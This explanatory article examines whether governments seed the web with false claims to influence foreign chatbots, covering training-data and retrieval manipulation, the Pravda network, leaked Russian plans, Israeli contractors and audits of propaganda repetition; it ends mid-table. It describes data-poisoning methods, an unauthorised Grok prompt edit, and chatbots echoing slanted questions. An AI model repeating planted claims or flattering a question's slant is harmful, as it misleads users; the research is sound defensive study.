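# Can governments plant false claims in AI models used abroad, and could anyone prove it?

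## How does a false political claim get into a chatbot's answer?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a mathematical system that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. American and Chinese companies make most of the well-known chatbots, and people in nearly every other country use them to ask about news, politics and war. Some governments, and contractors working for them, have tried to make foreign chatbots repeat the governments' claims. One suspected method is to flood the web with text meant for AI models rather than for people, which campaigners and researchers call LLM grooming. Whether anyone could prove that a given answer came from such an attempt depends first on how claims get into answers.

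Suppose the government of Norvia, an invented country at war with its neighbour Kelmark, falsely announces that its army has captured Ostrelka, a Kelmark village of four hundred people. Later, a person in a third country asks a chatbot who controls Ostrelka, and the chatbot answers that Norvia does. The error could have entered at four points: the text the model first learned from, the later training that turned it into an assistant, the standing instructions its developer attaches to every conversation, or the web pages the chatbot fetched while answering.

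### Pretraining text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The developer collects an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and trains the model to predict each next fragment of it. Each prediction is followed by a slight adjustment to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights end up storing much of what the text contained, but nobody can search them for "Ostrelka" as they could search a file. If most sentences about the village describe it as captured, the model's answers will tend to do the same.

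Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that has archived the web since 2008 and gives the archive away. Its July 2026 crawl alone holds 2.14 billion pages. Developers seldom train on the raw archive and instead use versions that they or others have filtered. According to Common Crawl, more than 80% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, came from a filtered version. Large companies also run their own crawlers.

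Anyone with a website can add to the pool, but their pages may not be collected, or may be filtered out later. Common Crawl's software gives priority to pages near the well-linked core of the web, which puts a new site without incoming links at a disadvantage. Whoever filters the archive can then remove pages that were collected. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the paper on a model from the Latvian company Tilde, describes filtering steps aimed specifically at Russian state propaganda. A Norvian press release would be less likely to get through if a developer filtered for Norvian propaganda in the same way.

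A page that gets through can remain in training data for a very long time. Common Crawl never rewrites its raw files, so developers can still use the archived copy after the original page is deleted. A finished model keeps its weights until someone trains it again, and *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the effect of particular training text without damaging the model. But this route is slow, because every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training text offers no reliable coverage. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in an early September post, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, that the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1 is the end of June 2026, so a false claim that a village was captured in July could not be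 in that model's weights.

Outsiders can search Common Crawl and the open datasets derived from it, but they cannot see which mixture of text a commercial developer used. Researchers can partly make up for this with a memorisation test, in which they give the model the start of a known text and check whether it completes the rest word for word. Waight and colleagues used twenty-word phrases and supplied the first ten words. A correct completion of a distinctive phrase suggests that the phrase was in the training text. A failure shows much less, because models reproduce only a fraction of the text they learned from. Researchers can also run experiments on open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, but the download does not usually include the training text.

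### Post-training

After pretraining, a model only continues text. Post-training teaches it to behave like an assistant, using example answers and scores that people or other models give to its attempts.

At this stage, the developer's staff can insert the Ostrelka claim, as can the contractors who write and grade answers for the developer and anyone able to put pressure on either group. Example answers that place the village behind Norvian lines would insert it directly. A general rule that never mentions Ostrelka could also insert it, such as one that rewards agreement with the Norvian government on all territorial questions. Either way, the change goes into the model's weights and lasts as long as that version does, or longer if the company reuses the material for the next version.

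Outsiders see little of this. Some companies publish statements of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's lengthy Model Spec. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and says that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with it. A strange answer can therefore come out of post-training when nobody wanted it. Waight and colleagues' examples of trouble with developers' own interventions include Google's suspension of Gemini's pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones.

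### Standing instructions

A developer can change a chatbot's answers without training the model by editing the system prompt, a text that comes before the user's first question and that the user normally does not see. In a harmless example from Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the prompt for Claude Opus 4 said that Donald Trump had won the presidential election of November 2024. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) explains why a later Claude model still needed such a reminder. Its training text ended too early and contained a good deal about Trump's false claim to have won in 2020, so without the reminder it would deny that he was president. Anthropic dropped the reminder in April 2026, when a model with a later cutoff no longer needed it. If a developer put the false claim about Ostrelka in the system prompt, every user of the app could get it the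 same afternoon.

Something close to this happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in May 2025, when someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of its chatbot Grok. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes the company as saying that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". When asked about a baseball player's salary, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit had bypassed xAI's review process. The behaviour stopped within a few hours. An instruction like this works only while it is in the prompt, and it does not change the model's weights.

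A model's maker, businesses that build products on the model, and users can all write instructions for it. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity. Businesses and users, however, can override the default of truthfulness with an explicit instruction. A Norvian news site could therefore use an American model and write the claim that Ostrelka was captured into its own prompt. A user could do the same in a private chat, which is one reason a screenshot of a false answer proves little.

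Anthropic publishes the version of its core prompt used in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions used when search is on. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts. Two months later, it blamed a line in the prompt for a run of antisemitic replies, but Willison could not find that line in the published history.

### Retrieved pages

In retrieval, a chatbot sends a query to a search engine when a user asks a question, then writes its answer using the text of the pages it receives. The model's weights don't change. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) distinguishes manipulating these pages from attacking training data for this reason, since the manipulation works on the live web "without touching the model at all". Retrieval is also the only way a two-day-old claim can get from the open web into an answer, because no model's training text is that recent.

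OpenAI's list of its crawlers shows that the same page can reach ChatGPT both through training and when ChatGPT looks something up. GPTBot collects pages that may be used for training, OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User visits a page when a user's question calls for it. Site owners can allow or block the first two separately, and if they allow both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. A newspaper in Kelmark might well block GPTBot to avoid giving its articles away, while a publisher of Norvian announcements has good reason to allow all three crawlers.

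Whoever publishes a page can change it, and the search engine determines whether it comes up. The effect lasts while the page is online and ranks well, perhaps for a few days, or for years if nobody writes anything better. Outsiders can see more here than at the other three points, because chatbots that search often link to their sources. But the same question may bring up different pages tomorrow, so an investigator has to save the answer and the pages together.

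The name of a small village is a particularly easy search term to manipulate. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) used the term "data voids" for search terms for which the available relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Their example was Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Almost nobody searched for the name, and the first page of results consisted largely of automatically generated pages like those that weather and property sites produce for every town in the country. They argued that someone could reach the first page with relative ease by using one new website and a little search optimisation. News can also create a data void suddenly. After the church shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, activists posted messages tying the gunman to the left-wing Antifa movement before reliable reports existed, and within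 hours the association had reached search results and a *Newsweek* headline.

*LLMs grooming or data voids*, an audit of four chatbots, extends the idea of data voids from search engines to chatbots that use them, which rely on whatever the search returns when good sources are missing. Ostrelka would be both kinds of void, because it was obscure before the war and many people suddenly wanted information about it afterwards. Deleting the Norvian pages would help only briefly because, as Golebiewski and boyd point out, similar new material can replace them unless somebody supplies something better.

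### False, slanted, silent or refusing

A chatbot's answer about Ostrelka can be bad without being false. "Norvian troops captured Ostrelka in May" is a false statement. "Norvia's defence ministry reports that its troops control Ostrelka" is true, but it is slanted if the answer omits Kelmark's denial. An omission is harder to notice, as when a chatbot is asked about the fighting in the district and lists Norvian advances but leaves out the villages that Kelmark still holds. The chatbot may also refuse to discuss the matter.

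A planted claim, in the strict sense, is a false factual claim that someone published or inserted so that AI models would repeat it. Only a false statement can meet that definition. Slant, omission and refusal may serve a government just as well, but they call for different evidence. Showing that an answer is slanted requires a standard of balance, and people at war do not agree on one. Omissions and refusals often have ordinary explanations. For example, Anthropic instructed Claude in April 2026 that it can decline to give one-word answers on contested issues, and a user who demanded a yes or no about Ostrelka might mistake the result for censorship. An answer that repeats the Norvian claim to reject it fits none of these categories, although a careless count of repetitions would include it.

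A false claim in a chatbot's answer does not prove that someone planted it either. Models sometimes make things up, which is called hallucination, and their information goes out of date. The Claude model mentioned earlier would have denied Trump's presidency, though nobody had planted that false claim.

### Three explanations for one sentence

Suppose the chatbot's whole answer is "Norvian forces have held Ostrelka since May." Apart from plain error, three things could explain it.

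The first way is to plant the claim from outside. A contractor for the Norvian government puts it on two hundred websites that hardly anyone visits, and a crawler or a search engine picks it up.

Composition bias is a slant that comes from what text exists and was collected, without anyone planning to influence the model. Norvian newspapers print the army's announcement because the law punishes those who contradict it, while the one good report from Kelmark is behind a paywall. A foreign developer collects what it can get. According to Waight and colleagues, traditional producers of high-quality text are generally making it harder to access, while governments have long given theirs away.

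In developer-side control, a government shapes a model through law or pressure on the company that builds it. In this case, a regulator requires a Norvian company's chatbot to follow the official account of the war, and the company trains it to do so.

The user reads the same seven words in each case. The point of entry doesn't settle which explanation is right either. People planting false claims will mostly use the open web, but they could also recruit one of the developer's employees. A government that controls a developer can dictate what goes into pretraining, which sites the search may return, and what the system prompt says. An employee who edits a prompt for personal political reasons, with no government involved, fits none of the three explanations.

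### State-coordinated media as a middle case

Planting is harder to distinguish from composition bias when the text comes from a state. Waight and colleagues use the term "state-coordinated media" for news that a government scripts or curates, whether or not readers can tell. They prefer it to "propaganda" because people also use that word to attack media they dislike. In China, their main case, the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends out scripts that both party and commercial newspapers print.

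A government deliberately decides what such text contains and, through censorship, what does not appear beside it. *TildeOpen LLM* describes this censorship in Russia, where the law suppresses dissent from the state's position on certain subjects, so Russian-language pages on those subjects lean one way without any "organic societal consensus" behind them. But the text is usually meant for human readers, and the government may not have intended it to enter a training dataset and tilt a foreign model. Waight and colleagues compare the mechanism to data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training text, but note that the mechanism "does not necessarily require intent". In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, written for a general audience in Good Authority, the same researchers say they have no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence models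 in the past, but that there is every reason to expect them to try in future.

By the definitions used here, a report of Ostrelka's capture in a Norvian army newspaper, written for Norvian readers, is a deliberate falsehood but not a planted claim. If a model absorbs it, the result is composition bias, even though its source is propaganda. Someone might then translate the same report into forty languages and post it on sites with almost no visitors, much as the pro-Kremlin Pravda network republishes Russian state content. The wording would be the same, and a memorisation test would give the same result for both versions. The purpose may be different, but evidence of that has to come from the conduct of the people who translated and posted the report.

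## Which governments have tried to influence foreign chatbots?

Contractors for Russia and Israel have left written evidence of their aims. Some of it is in files that hackers published, and some is in forms that American law requires foreign governments' publicists to submit. No such documents have surfaced for the best-known case, the Pravda network, so campaigners infer its aim from what its websites look like and how few people visit them.

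### The Pravda network

Viginum, the French government's agency against foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. It counted 193 websites pushing pro-Kremlin narratives across Europe. Andreyeva writes in *Taming the Machines* that a Crimean firm called TigerWeb runs them. The firm's head, Yevgeny Shevchenko, once worked for a company that maintains official websites for the regional government. That job links him to the state, but it doesn't show that the state paid for the network, and Andreyeva names no client.

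Counts of the sites vary. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* gives about 150, while *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes hundreds of news aggregators. DFRLab found that the sites targeted more than eighty countries and regions and relied heavily on machine translation. The usual figure for their output is 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly ten thousand a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) attributes it to the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation. The sites copy nearly all of these articles from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin bloggers.

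The American Sunlight Project published its own investigation in February 2025 and coined the term "LLM grooming." It found that the sites had almost no genuine visitors or social media following. Millions of articles with so few readers were probably not written for people, and the group concluded that the network's primary purpose was to get Russian claims into training data and AI systems.

This inference is reasonable, but there are other possible reasons for running websites with few readers. A contractor paid by volume would also publish millions of articles and might not care who read them. The sites could also be meant for the occasional person who searches for a rumour and finds a page that seems to confirm it. DFRLab traces the network's pro-Kremlin output back to 2014, eight years before ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots cannot have been its original audience, although its operators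 may have started targeting them later.

Other researchers have since expressed more certainty that the network targets chatbots than the evidence supports. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, wrote that their employer NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had "confirmed" that the network was targeting chatbots rather than human readers. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls the intention almost certain. NewsGuard's audit found that chatbots repeated the network's claims, which is evidence of its reach but not of its purpose. DFRLab observed that the operators have made the English-language site easy to crawl, with a directory that leads automated visitors to its pages, but any publisher who wants traffic from Google does the same. Viginum also documented that links to the sites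 were systematically inserted into Wikipedia articles, but those links could influence search engines or human readers as well as language models.

Sadeghi and Blachez had one more piece of evidence, a remark by a man who was openly talking about AI.

### John Mark Dougan

John Mark Dougan is a former American sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia in 2016 and became a propagandist there. In January 2025, he told a conference of Russian officials in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi and Blachez present the remark as a forecast of what the Pravda network went on to do. But Dougan had his own websites, and in *Dougan-Leak*, an article for the fact-checking site Mimikama, Wannenmacher (2026) cautions against simply equating Dougan's work with the network. Dougan's remark is evidence of his own ambitions and of what Russian officials had heard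 about the idea, but not of what TigerWeb wanted.

In November 2026, hackers published files from Dougan's computers that revealed much more about him. Bernhard (2026) explains in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront"* that an anonymous source gave the German newsroom CORRECTIV access to the files in advance, and that its reporters checked samples against other data. One person whose email was in the files confirmed having sent it. Dougan also told NewsGuard that the leak was authentic.

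The evidence of who funded Dougan is fairly good. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, financed his activity. In 2022 and 2023, an associate named Yuri Khoroshevsky regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running his fake websites. Earlier media reports place Khoroshevsky in Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

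The files show that Dougan had a program that used AI to fill more than forty websites, some of them posing as American local newspapers, with thousands of rewritten articles. The AI was instructed to write from a pro-Russian perspective. In a chat with Claude, which he used as a writing assistant, Dougan said he produced 43,000 articles a month, a figure Wannenmacher reports but did not verify. An undated document describes how steady publication would make the sites more visible in search engines. In another file, Dougan asks for Russian news archives to adapt a language model, but CORRECTIV could not tell whether he sent the request.

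Adapting a model would have given Dougan a slanted chatbot of his own without changing anyone else's. Raising the ranking of his sites in search results, however, could affect foreign chatbots that use retrieval, and Wannenmacher describes this as part of the plan. Nothing in the leak shows that Dougan succeeded in altering a well-known chatbot.

Dougan's promise to change the world's AI should probably be read with caution, because he had an interest in selling his services. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, draws on the same correspondence. It describes him as largely forgotten and short of money by 2026, and still offering his services to security officials who had grown tired of him. He had also claimed to be the hacker Guccifer 2.0.

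### The Social Design Agency's copies of Wikipedia

The Social Design Agency is a Moscow public relations firm that the United States, Britain and the European Union have sanctioned for spreading disinformation on the Kremlin's behalf. In the spring of 2026, hackers published files that appear to come from the firm. The Bloomberg article *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) covers 73 of them, dating from May 2023 to April 2026. Besides the usual plans for social media, the files contain proposals for news outlets, fake think tanks and Wikipedia-style reference sites.

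In this case, the record includes the state's own officials. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* traces the leak to a communications platform shared by employees of the Kremlin and the agency. Sofia Zakharova, an official in the presidential administration, used it to discuss funding and approvals under the alias "Kristin Kiler". In a July 2024 chat, she was still waiting for a go-ahead from "SVK", the initials of Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin's first deputy chief of staff. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) add in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* that an FBI agent had testified in 2024 that the agency was under the presidential administration's "direction and control".

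One proposal, dated 14 April 2026, concerns Armenia, which was to hold an election on 7 June. The agency would clone Wikipedia and add Russia-friendly material to the clone's most-read pages, including invented crimes by a leading politician. The proposal forecast 5,000 visitors a day within three months and called for hosting the site in Turkey to hide that Russians were running it. Media.am's *Leaked SDA Files Show Hybrid Operations Against Armenia* (2026) describes a plan to outrank the real Wikipedia on Google and gives a total of more than 50,000 edited pages.

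Some of what the documents describe existed. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia that had been registered in January. One carried what looked like the Russian Wikipedia's article on the Armenian diaspora, minus its references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union. The hosting provider suspended all three on 9 June, two days after the election. But the reported details of the Armenian proposal are about search rankings and human visitors, and its measure of success was a number of readers. Baker and Bengani still treat chatbots as a target of the whole effort, and a chatbot that searches the web might well find the same pages.

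The German project differs in that its planners included AI in their targets. A document dated 15 January 2026 records 200,000 existing web pages and sets monthly goals of editing 100 articles aimed at search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*, which summarises a report by the German news portal T-Online, mentions ChatGPT as an example of such a platform. It gives higher monthly figures of about 500 articles edited by hand and 200 optimised for search engines. The two reports may be based on different documents, or on different versions of the same one.

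"Train" almost certainly doesn't mean what an AI developer means by it, since the agency has no access to the weights of ChatGPT or its rivals. The planners might have meant publishing pages for crawlers to collect, getting a chatbot to cite them, or pasting articles into a chat window. Whichever they meant, the task had a monthly quota. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official interviewed by Bloomberg, thinks the operators want to get into chatbots indirectly, by flooding search engines with pages that back each other up.

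The 200,000 pages are harder to assess because the planning document does not name the websites, so outsiders cannot count them. Laine and colleagues quote a related file that describes an AI-driven "self-filling knowledge base" whose servers were running and whose "web shells" had been created. These shells may not hold much text. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia seldom last because they lack the editors to keep the information up to date. The planners may intend automatic filling to solve that problem, although a site meant for crawlers might not need to be current.

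The leak has weaknesses as evidence. Most of the files carry no agency logo, and Laine and colleagues note that many have no clear author, so a given plan could have come from the agency, the presidential administration or somewhere else. Media.am warns that someone could have mixed forgeries in with real documents, though it thinks the material is probably genuine. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, and the European officials and researchers whom Bloomberg consulted also think it is probably genuine. Screenshots in the leak show 42 websites inside the operation's publishing software. In the best check of the material, Baker and Bengani used old internet address records to confirm that all 42 had existed, nearly all of them at one address in Russia.

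The same files include a think tank called the World Center for Strategic Studies, which publishes unsigned analyses. One analysis summarises a paper presented at a French research institute and concludes that Europe faces a political and economic crisis. The original paper has no such conclusion.

### Israel's registered contractors

Israel also has a think tank without named authors, but public US filings describe some of the country's publicity work. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Department of Justice and describe that work. Clock Tower X, a company owned by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered its work for Israel in 2025. Its services included "GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale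 contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026).

The phrase is clumsy, but it is almost certainly a promise to affect how ChatGPT, and perhaps similar chatbots, present a subject. It includes no explanation of how the company would do this and no promise to spread falsehoods. The $46.5 million is the value of the whole contract, not just the AI work.

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy came to light in August 2026. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) credits Politico with spotting it first. An American advertising firm, Piro, runs the institute's website with Israeli money. Piro is a subcontractor of the French firm Havas Media, which also has to file as a foreign agent, according to *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* (Novak, 2026). The institute has no legal existence or physical address.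 *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel sought to game* (The Guardian, 2026) counted 124 reports, totaling over 560,000 words, in nine days.

Very few people could read that much, and there are other signs that the site is meant for machines. Every headline is the sort of question people ask chatbots, such as whether there is a policy of starvation in Gaza. The site has an llms.txt file, which is meant to help language models read it. Piro advertises a service for shaping what chatbots say. Gault ran three of the articles through an AI-writing detector, which classed everything but the bibliographies as machine-written, although Novak could not independently confirm this. However, the official filing gives a more conventional aim, to "educate the U.S. public" about Israel through "publicly distributed content". The conclusion that Piro built the site for AI models is therefore an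 inference, though a strong one.

The institute rejects the charge of anonymity. Its website names the registered agent at the foot of every page, and each report is on file at the Department of Justice. It calls leaving out the researchers' names a considered editorial position, because "a finding should stand or fall on its sources" and the subject attracts harassment. The institute does disclose who it is, unlike the operators in the Russian cases, who tried to hide their identities. Anyone who opens a Hanover page can find out who is behind it, but chatbot users will find out only if they follow the link or the chatbot passes the disclosure on. The institute's case for omitting names is less convincing, because its articles cite real sources without linking to them, which makes those sources harder to check.

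Much of the output is also argument rather than false fact. One report stresses how much food aid has reached Gaza, which Novak reads as an attempt to counter accounts of Israel blocking supplies. Others suggest that anti-Zionism is the same as antisemitism. The article on starvation argues that several organisations reaching the same conclusion by the same method provide no more evidence than one. Readers may find all of this slanted or wrong, but an opinion about what counts as antisemitism is not a planted claim in the strict sense used here. Nor is a true figure for food deliveries, even if the report leaves out important facts about who received the food.

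### The commercial trade behind it

Piro's work for Israel uses methods from commercial marketing. Companies have long paid for search engine optimisation, which aims to get a page near the top of Google's results. A newer practice, generative engine optimisation, aims to get a brand into chatbots' answers. Piro sells its version as "AI Story Optimization". Its co-founder Daniel Rosenberg pitched it to customers on LinkedIn by saying, "If the models don't understand your story, they'll tell someone else's." The firm looks for places where a client's story is thin or missing in the material that models draw on, including Reddit threads, video transcripts and product reviews, and tries to strengthen it there.

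A government may buy this service for ordinary reasons, just as it may buy an advertisement. A tourist board that wants chatbots to get its ferry timetable right might hire the same firm as a propagandist, so signs of optimisation are weak evidence of a state operation. Candidates' supporters seem to have discovered the trade as well. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT cited websites that look like local newspapers in about half its answers on competitive US House races. Ten of the sites each promote a single Democratic candidate. One, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published sixteen stories, all about the same man. NPR could not find out who runs the sites, and nothing in the report points to a foreign government.

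### Glassbridge

In 2024, Google's threat intelligence team attributed the websites it calls Glassbridge to a group of interconnected Chinese public relations firms. The firms deliberately disguise Chinese state media under new names and distribute it to new audiences, partly by clandestine means. This is not evidence of an interest in AI models.

The design of the sites suggests that the firms were not thinking about models. DFRLab found that a Glassbridge page loads its text only after the visitor's browser runs a script. Common Crawl's software does not run such scripts, so it archives the page without the article. DFRLab checked several archived pages and found no article text. A crawler that runs scripts would capture the articles, but a firm that wanted its text in training data would probably not have built its pages this way. Glassbridge sites also host paid press releases that crawlers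 can read, including some from Chinese state television. DFRLab treats the difference between the articles and the press releases as a side effect of how the pages were made, not a strategy.

China also has less need to influence other countries' models, because Chinese companies make chatbots that people abroad use, and Beijing can shape those through the developers. Andreyeva argues that Russia has little choice but to influence foreign models through the web, because it has no model that can compete internationally. She also notes that Iran and North Korea use AI to write and translate propaganda, but that neither is known to have made a comparable attempt to contaminate the models themselves.

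### How directly the evidence points to AI models

The Clock Tower X filing is the most direct evidence, because a government's registered contractor stated the aim in a public document that identifies the client. The Social Design Agency's German plan is the next most direct. Its target is more specific than anything in the Israeli filing, and Kremlin officials discuss funding in the same leak, but the files are stolen and their authorship is uncertain.

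Dougan's remark in Moscow was also explicit, and a man with reported GRU ties was sending him proof of payment for his websites, but the payments do not show that the people behind them cared about chatbots. The Hanover Institute ranks just below him, though the order could reasonably be reversed. Its funding is on the public record and its website looks made for machines, but in its filing it mentions only educating the American public. The Pravda network is famous but ranks well below all of these, because the case that it was aimed at AI rests on empty websites and on remarks by someone who did not run them. There is no sign that Glassbridge was aimed at AI, and some evidence that it was not.

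The order would be different if the question were who planned to feed models false facts. Clock Tower X promised to influence framing, and the Hanover Institute mostly makes arguments rather than factual claims. The Social Design Agency's files include both invented crimes and a quota for AI platforms, but in the details reported so far, these appear in separate proposals, the Armenian and the German one respectively.

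## How often do chatbots repeat state propaganda found on the web?

None of these plans and filings shows that the effort works. To find out, researchers run audits, in which they ask chatbots about known propaganda and classify the answers. Seven audits from March 2025 to December 2026 found repetition rates from 4% to 71%. Most of that spread comes from how the auditors chose their questions and what they counted as repeating a claim. The language of the question also matters, mainly when it is Russian.

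The audits tested chatbots that can search the web, so the results mostly reflect what the chatbots retrieved, although some of the false claims may have come from the models' weights.

### How the auditors chose their questions

The best-known figure comes from March 2025, when Sadeghi and Blachez reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. NewsGuard tested the chatbots on fifteen false stories the network had spread. According to Daly, a reporter for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, it put each story to each chatbot in three ways: innocently, in a leading way, and as someone with bad intentions would. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* reports that 33.55% of the 450 responses repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% offered no answer.

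Two of the three wordings pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood, and some of the stories were obscure. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) shows Mistral's chatbot citing a Pravda article for a false story about a Ukrainian interpreter who had fled to Bulgaria. Few people would ask about that interpreter unless they had already come across the story.

NewsGuard's later rounds tested other claims, so they can't be used to tell whether the rate for the Pravda network has changed. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% across eleven chatbots for January 2026, but that figure covers ten false claims then in the news, regardless of who had spread them. In a separate audit of Claude alone, NewsGuard asked about pro-Kremlin falsehoods the way typical users would, and Claude repeated them 15% of the time. NewsGuard also sells AI companies data for debunking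 false claims, so it benefits when people worry about chatbots. That doesn't justify dismissing its count, but it is a reason to want its full list of questions.

*LLMs grooming or data voids* reports a much lower rate from a test on 22 April 2025, less than two months after NewsGuard's. The researchers typed thirteen English prompts into the public versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They did this four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, because chatbots' answers vary. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

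Five of the thirteen prompts came from NewsGuard's report, and three dealt with claims that major media had widely debunked. The other five matched details in Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, that were too obscure for anyone to have debunked. The same chatbots answered all the prompts on the same day. The prompts about the three well-known claims produced no Pravda links in 96 answers, while the ten narrower prompts produced all 34 links in 320 answers.

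Wording has a similar effect. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, put fifteen questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited a source attributed to the Russian state. Each of five topics had a neutral question, a biased one and one the study calls malicious. On military recruitment, the neutral question was whether Ukraine was having trouble finding soldiers, and the biased one was when it would surrender. In the malicious one, the user claimed to be a journalist and asked for examples of Ukraine forcibly grabbing men off the street to conscript them.

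Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones. Maristany de las Casas attributes the increase to chatbots' known tendency to go along with the slant of a question. Another, simpler reason is that Russian media report heavily on Ukrainian conscription, so a request for examples of its abuses will bring up Russian media, even if some of the examples are real.

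*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes another audit, which Miller led at the British think tank Demos. The researchers took fifty claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, including one that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. The Foundation presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, founded it in 2021, and both the United States and the EU have sanctioned it. The researchers put the claims to five models in English, German and French. Of the 3,000 answers they collected, 16.6% served the Foundation's purposes in some way.

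For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a group that analyses disinformation on news sites, tested chatbots only on data voids. These are topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover, such as the capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which never happened. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. These figures are close to a worst case, because GDI deliberately chose topics with little of the reliable coverage that normally keeps chatbots from repeating false claims.

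*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) summarises a paper that the two Princeton researchers published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their software generated 6,000 questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. When the questions were about Kremlin narratives, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with those narratives. The rate was even lower for questions based on ordinary news.

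Greene and Shapiro say that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small, but size can't be the whole explanation, because a small sample is as likely to come out too low as too high. With 450 independent answers, chance could move NewsGuard's 33% by about four percentage points either way. But NewsGuard collected thirty answers about each story, and chatbots may well succeed or fail together on the same story. If they always did, the sample would in effect be fifteen stories, and the margin would be more than twenty points either way.

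*Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, a May 2026 preprint, also objects in its abstract that earlier auditors built their questions by opaque procedures. Auditors can discover weaknesses by looking for questions that chatbots get wrong, but the resulting percentage mostly reflects how they chose the questions.

An audit's percentage can't show how many people are misled, because that also depends on how often people ask such questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids* argues that a user gets disinformation only when the question is very specific, the topic is poorly covered and the chatbot's safeguards fail. The paper calls for AI companies to publish aggregated data on what people ask. Until they do, the 10% ceiling from Greene and Shapiro's propaganda questions is probably a better guide to an ordinary conversation about Ukraine than GDI's 70%, and even 10% is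 likely to be too high.

### What counted as repeating a claim

The seventh audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), comes from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. It examined which sources four AI search assistants cited in 18,263 answers collected during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Its results should be listed separately from NewsGuard's, because citing a source is different from repeating a false claim.

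| Audit | Answers | What the auditors counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 450 | Repeated a false claim from the Pravda network | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids*, October 2025 | 416 | Confirmed a false claim | 5% |
| Same audit | 416 | Cited a Pravda site | 8% |
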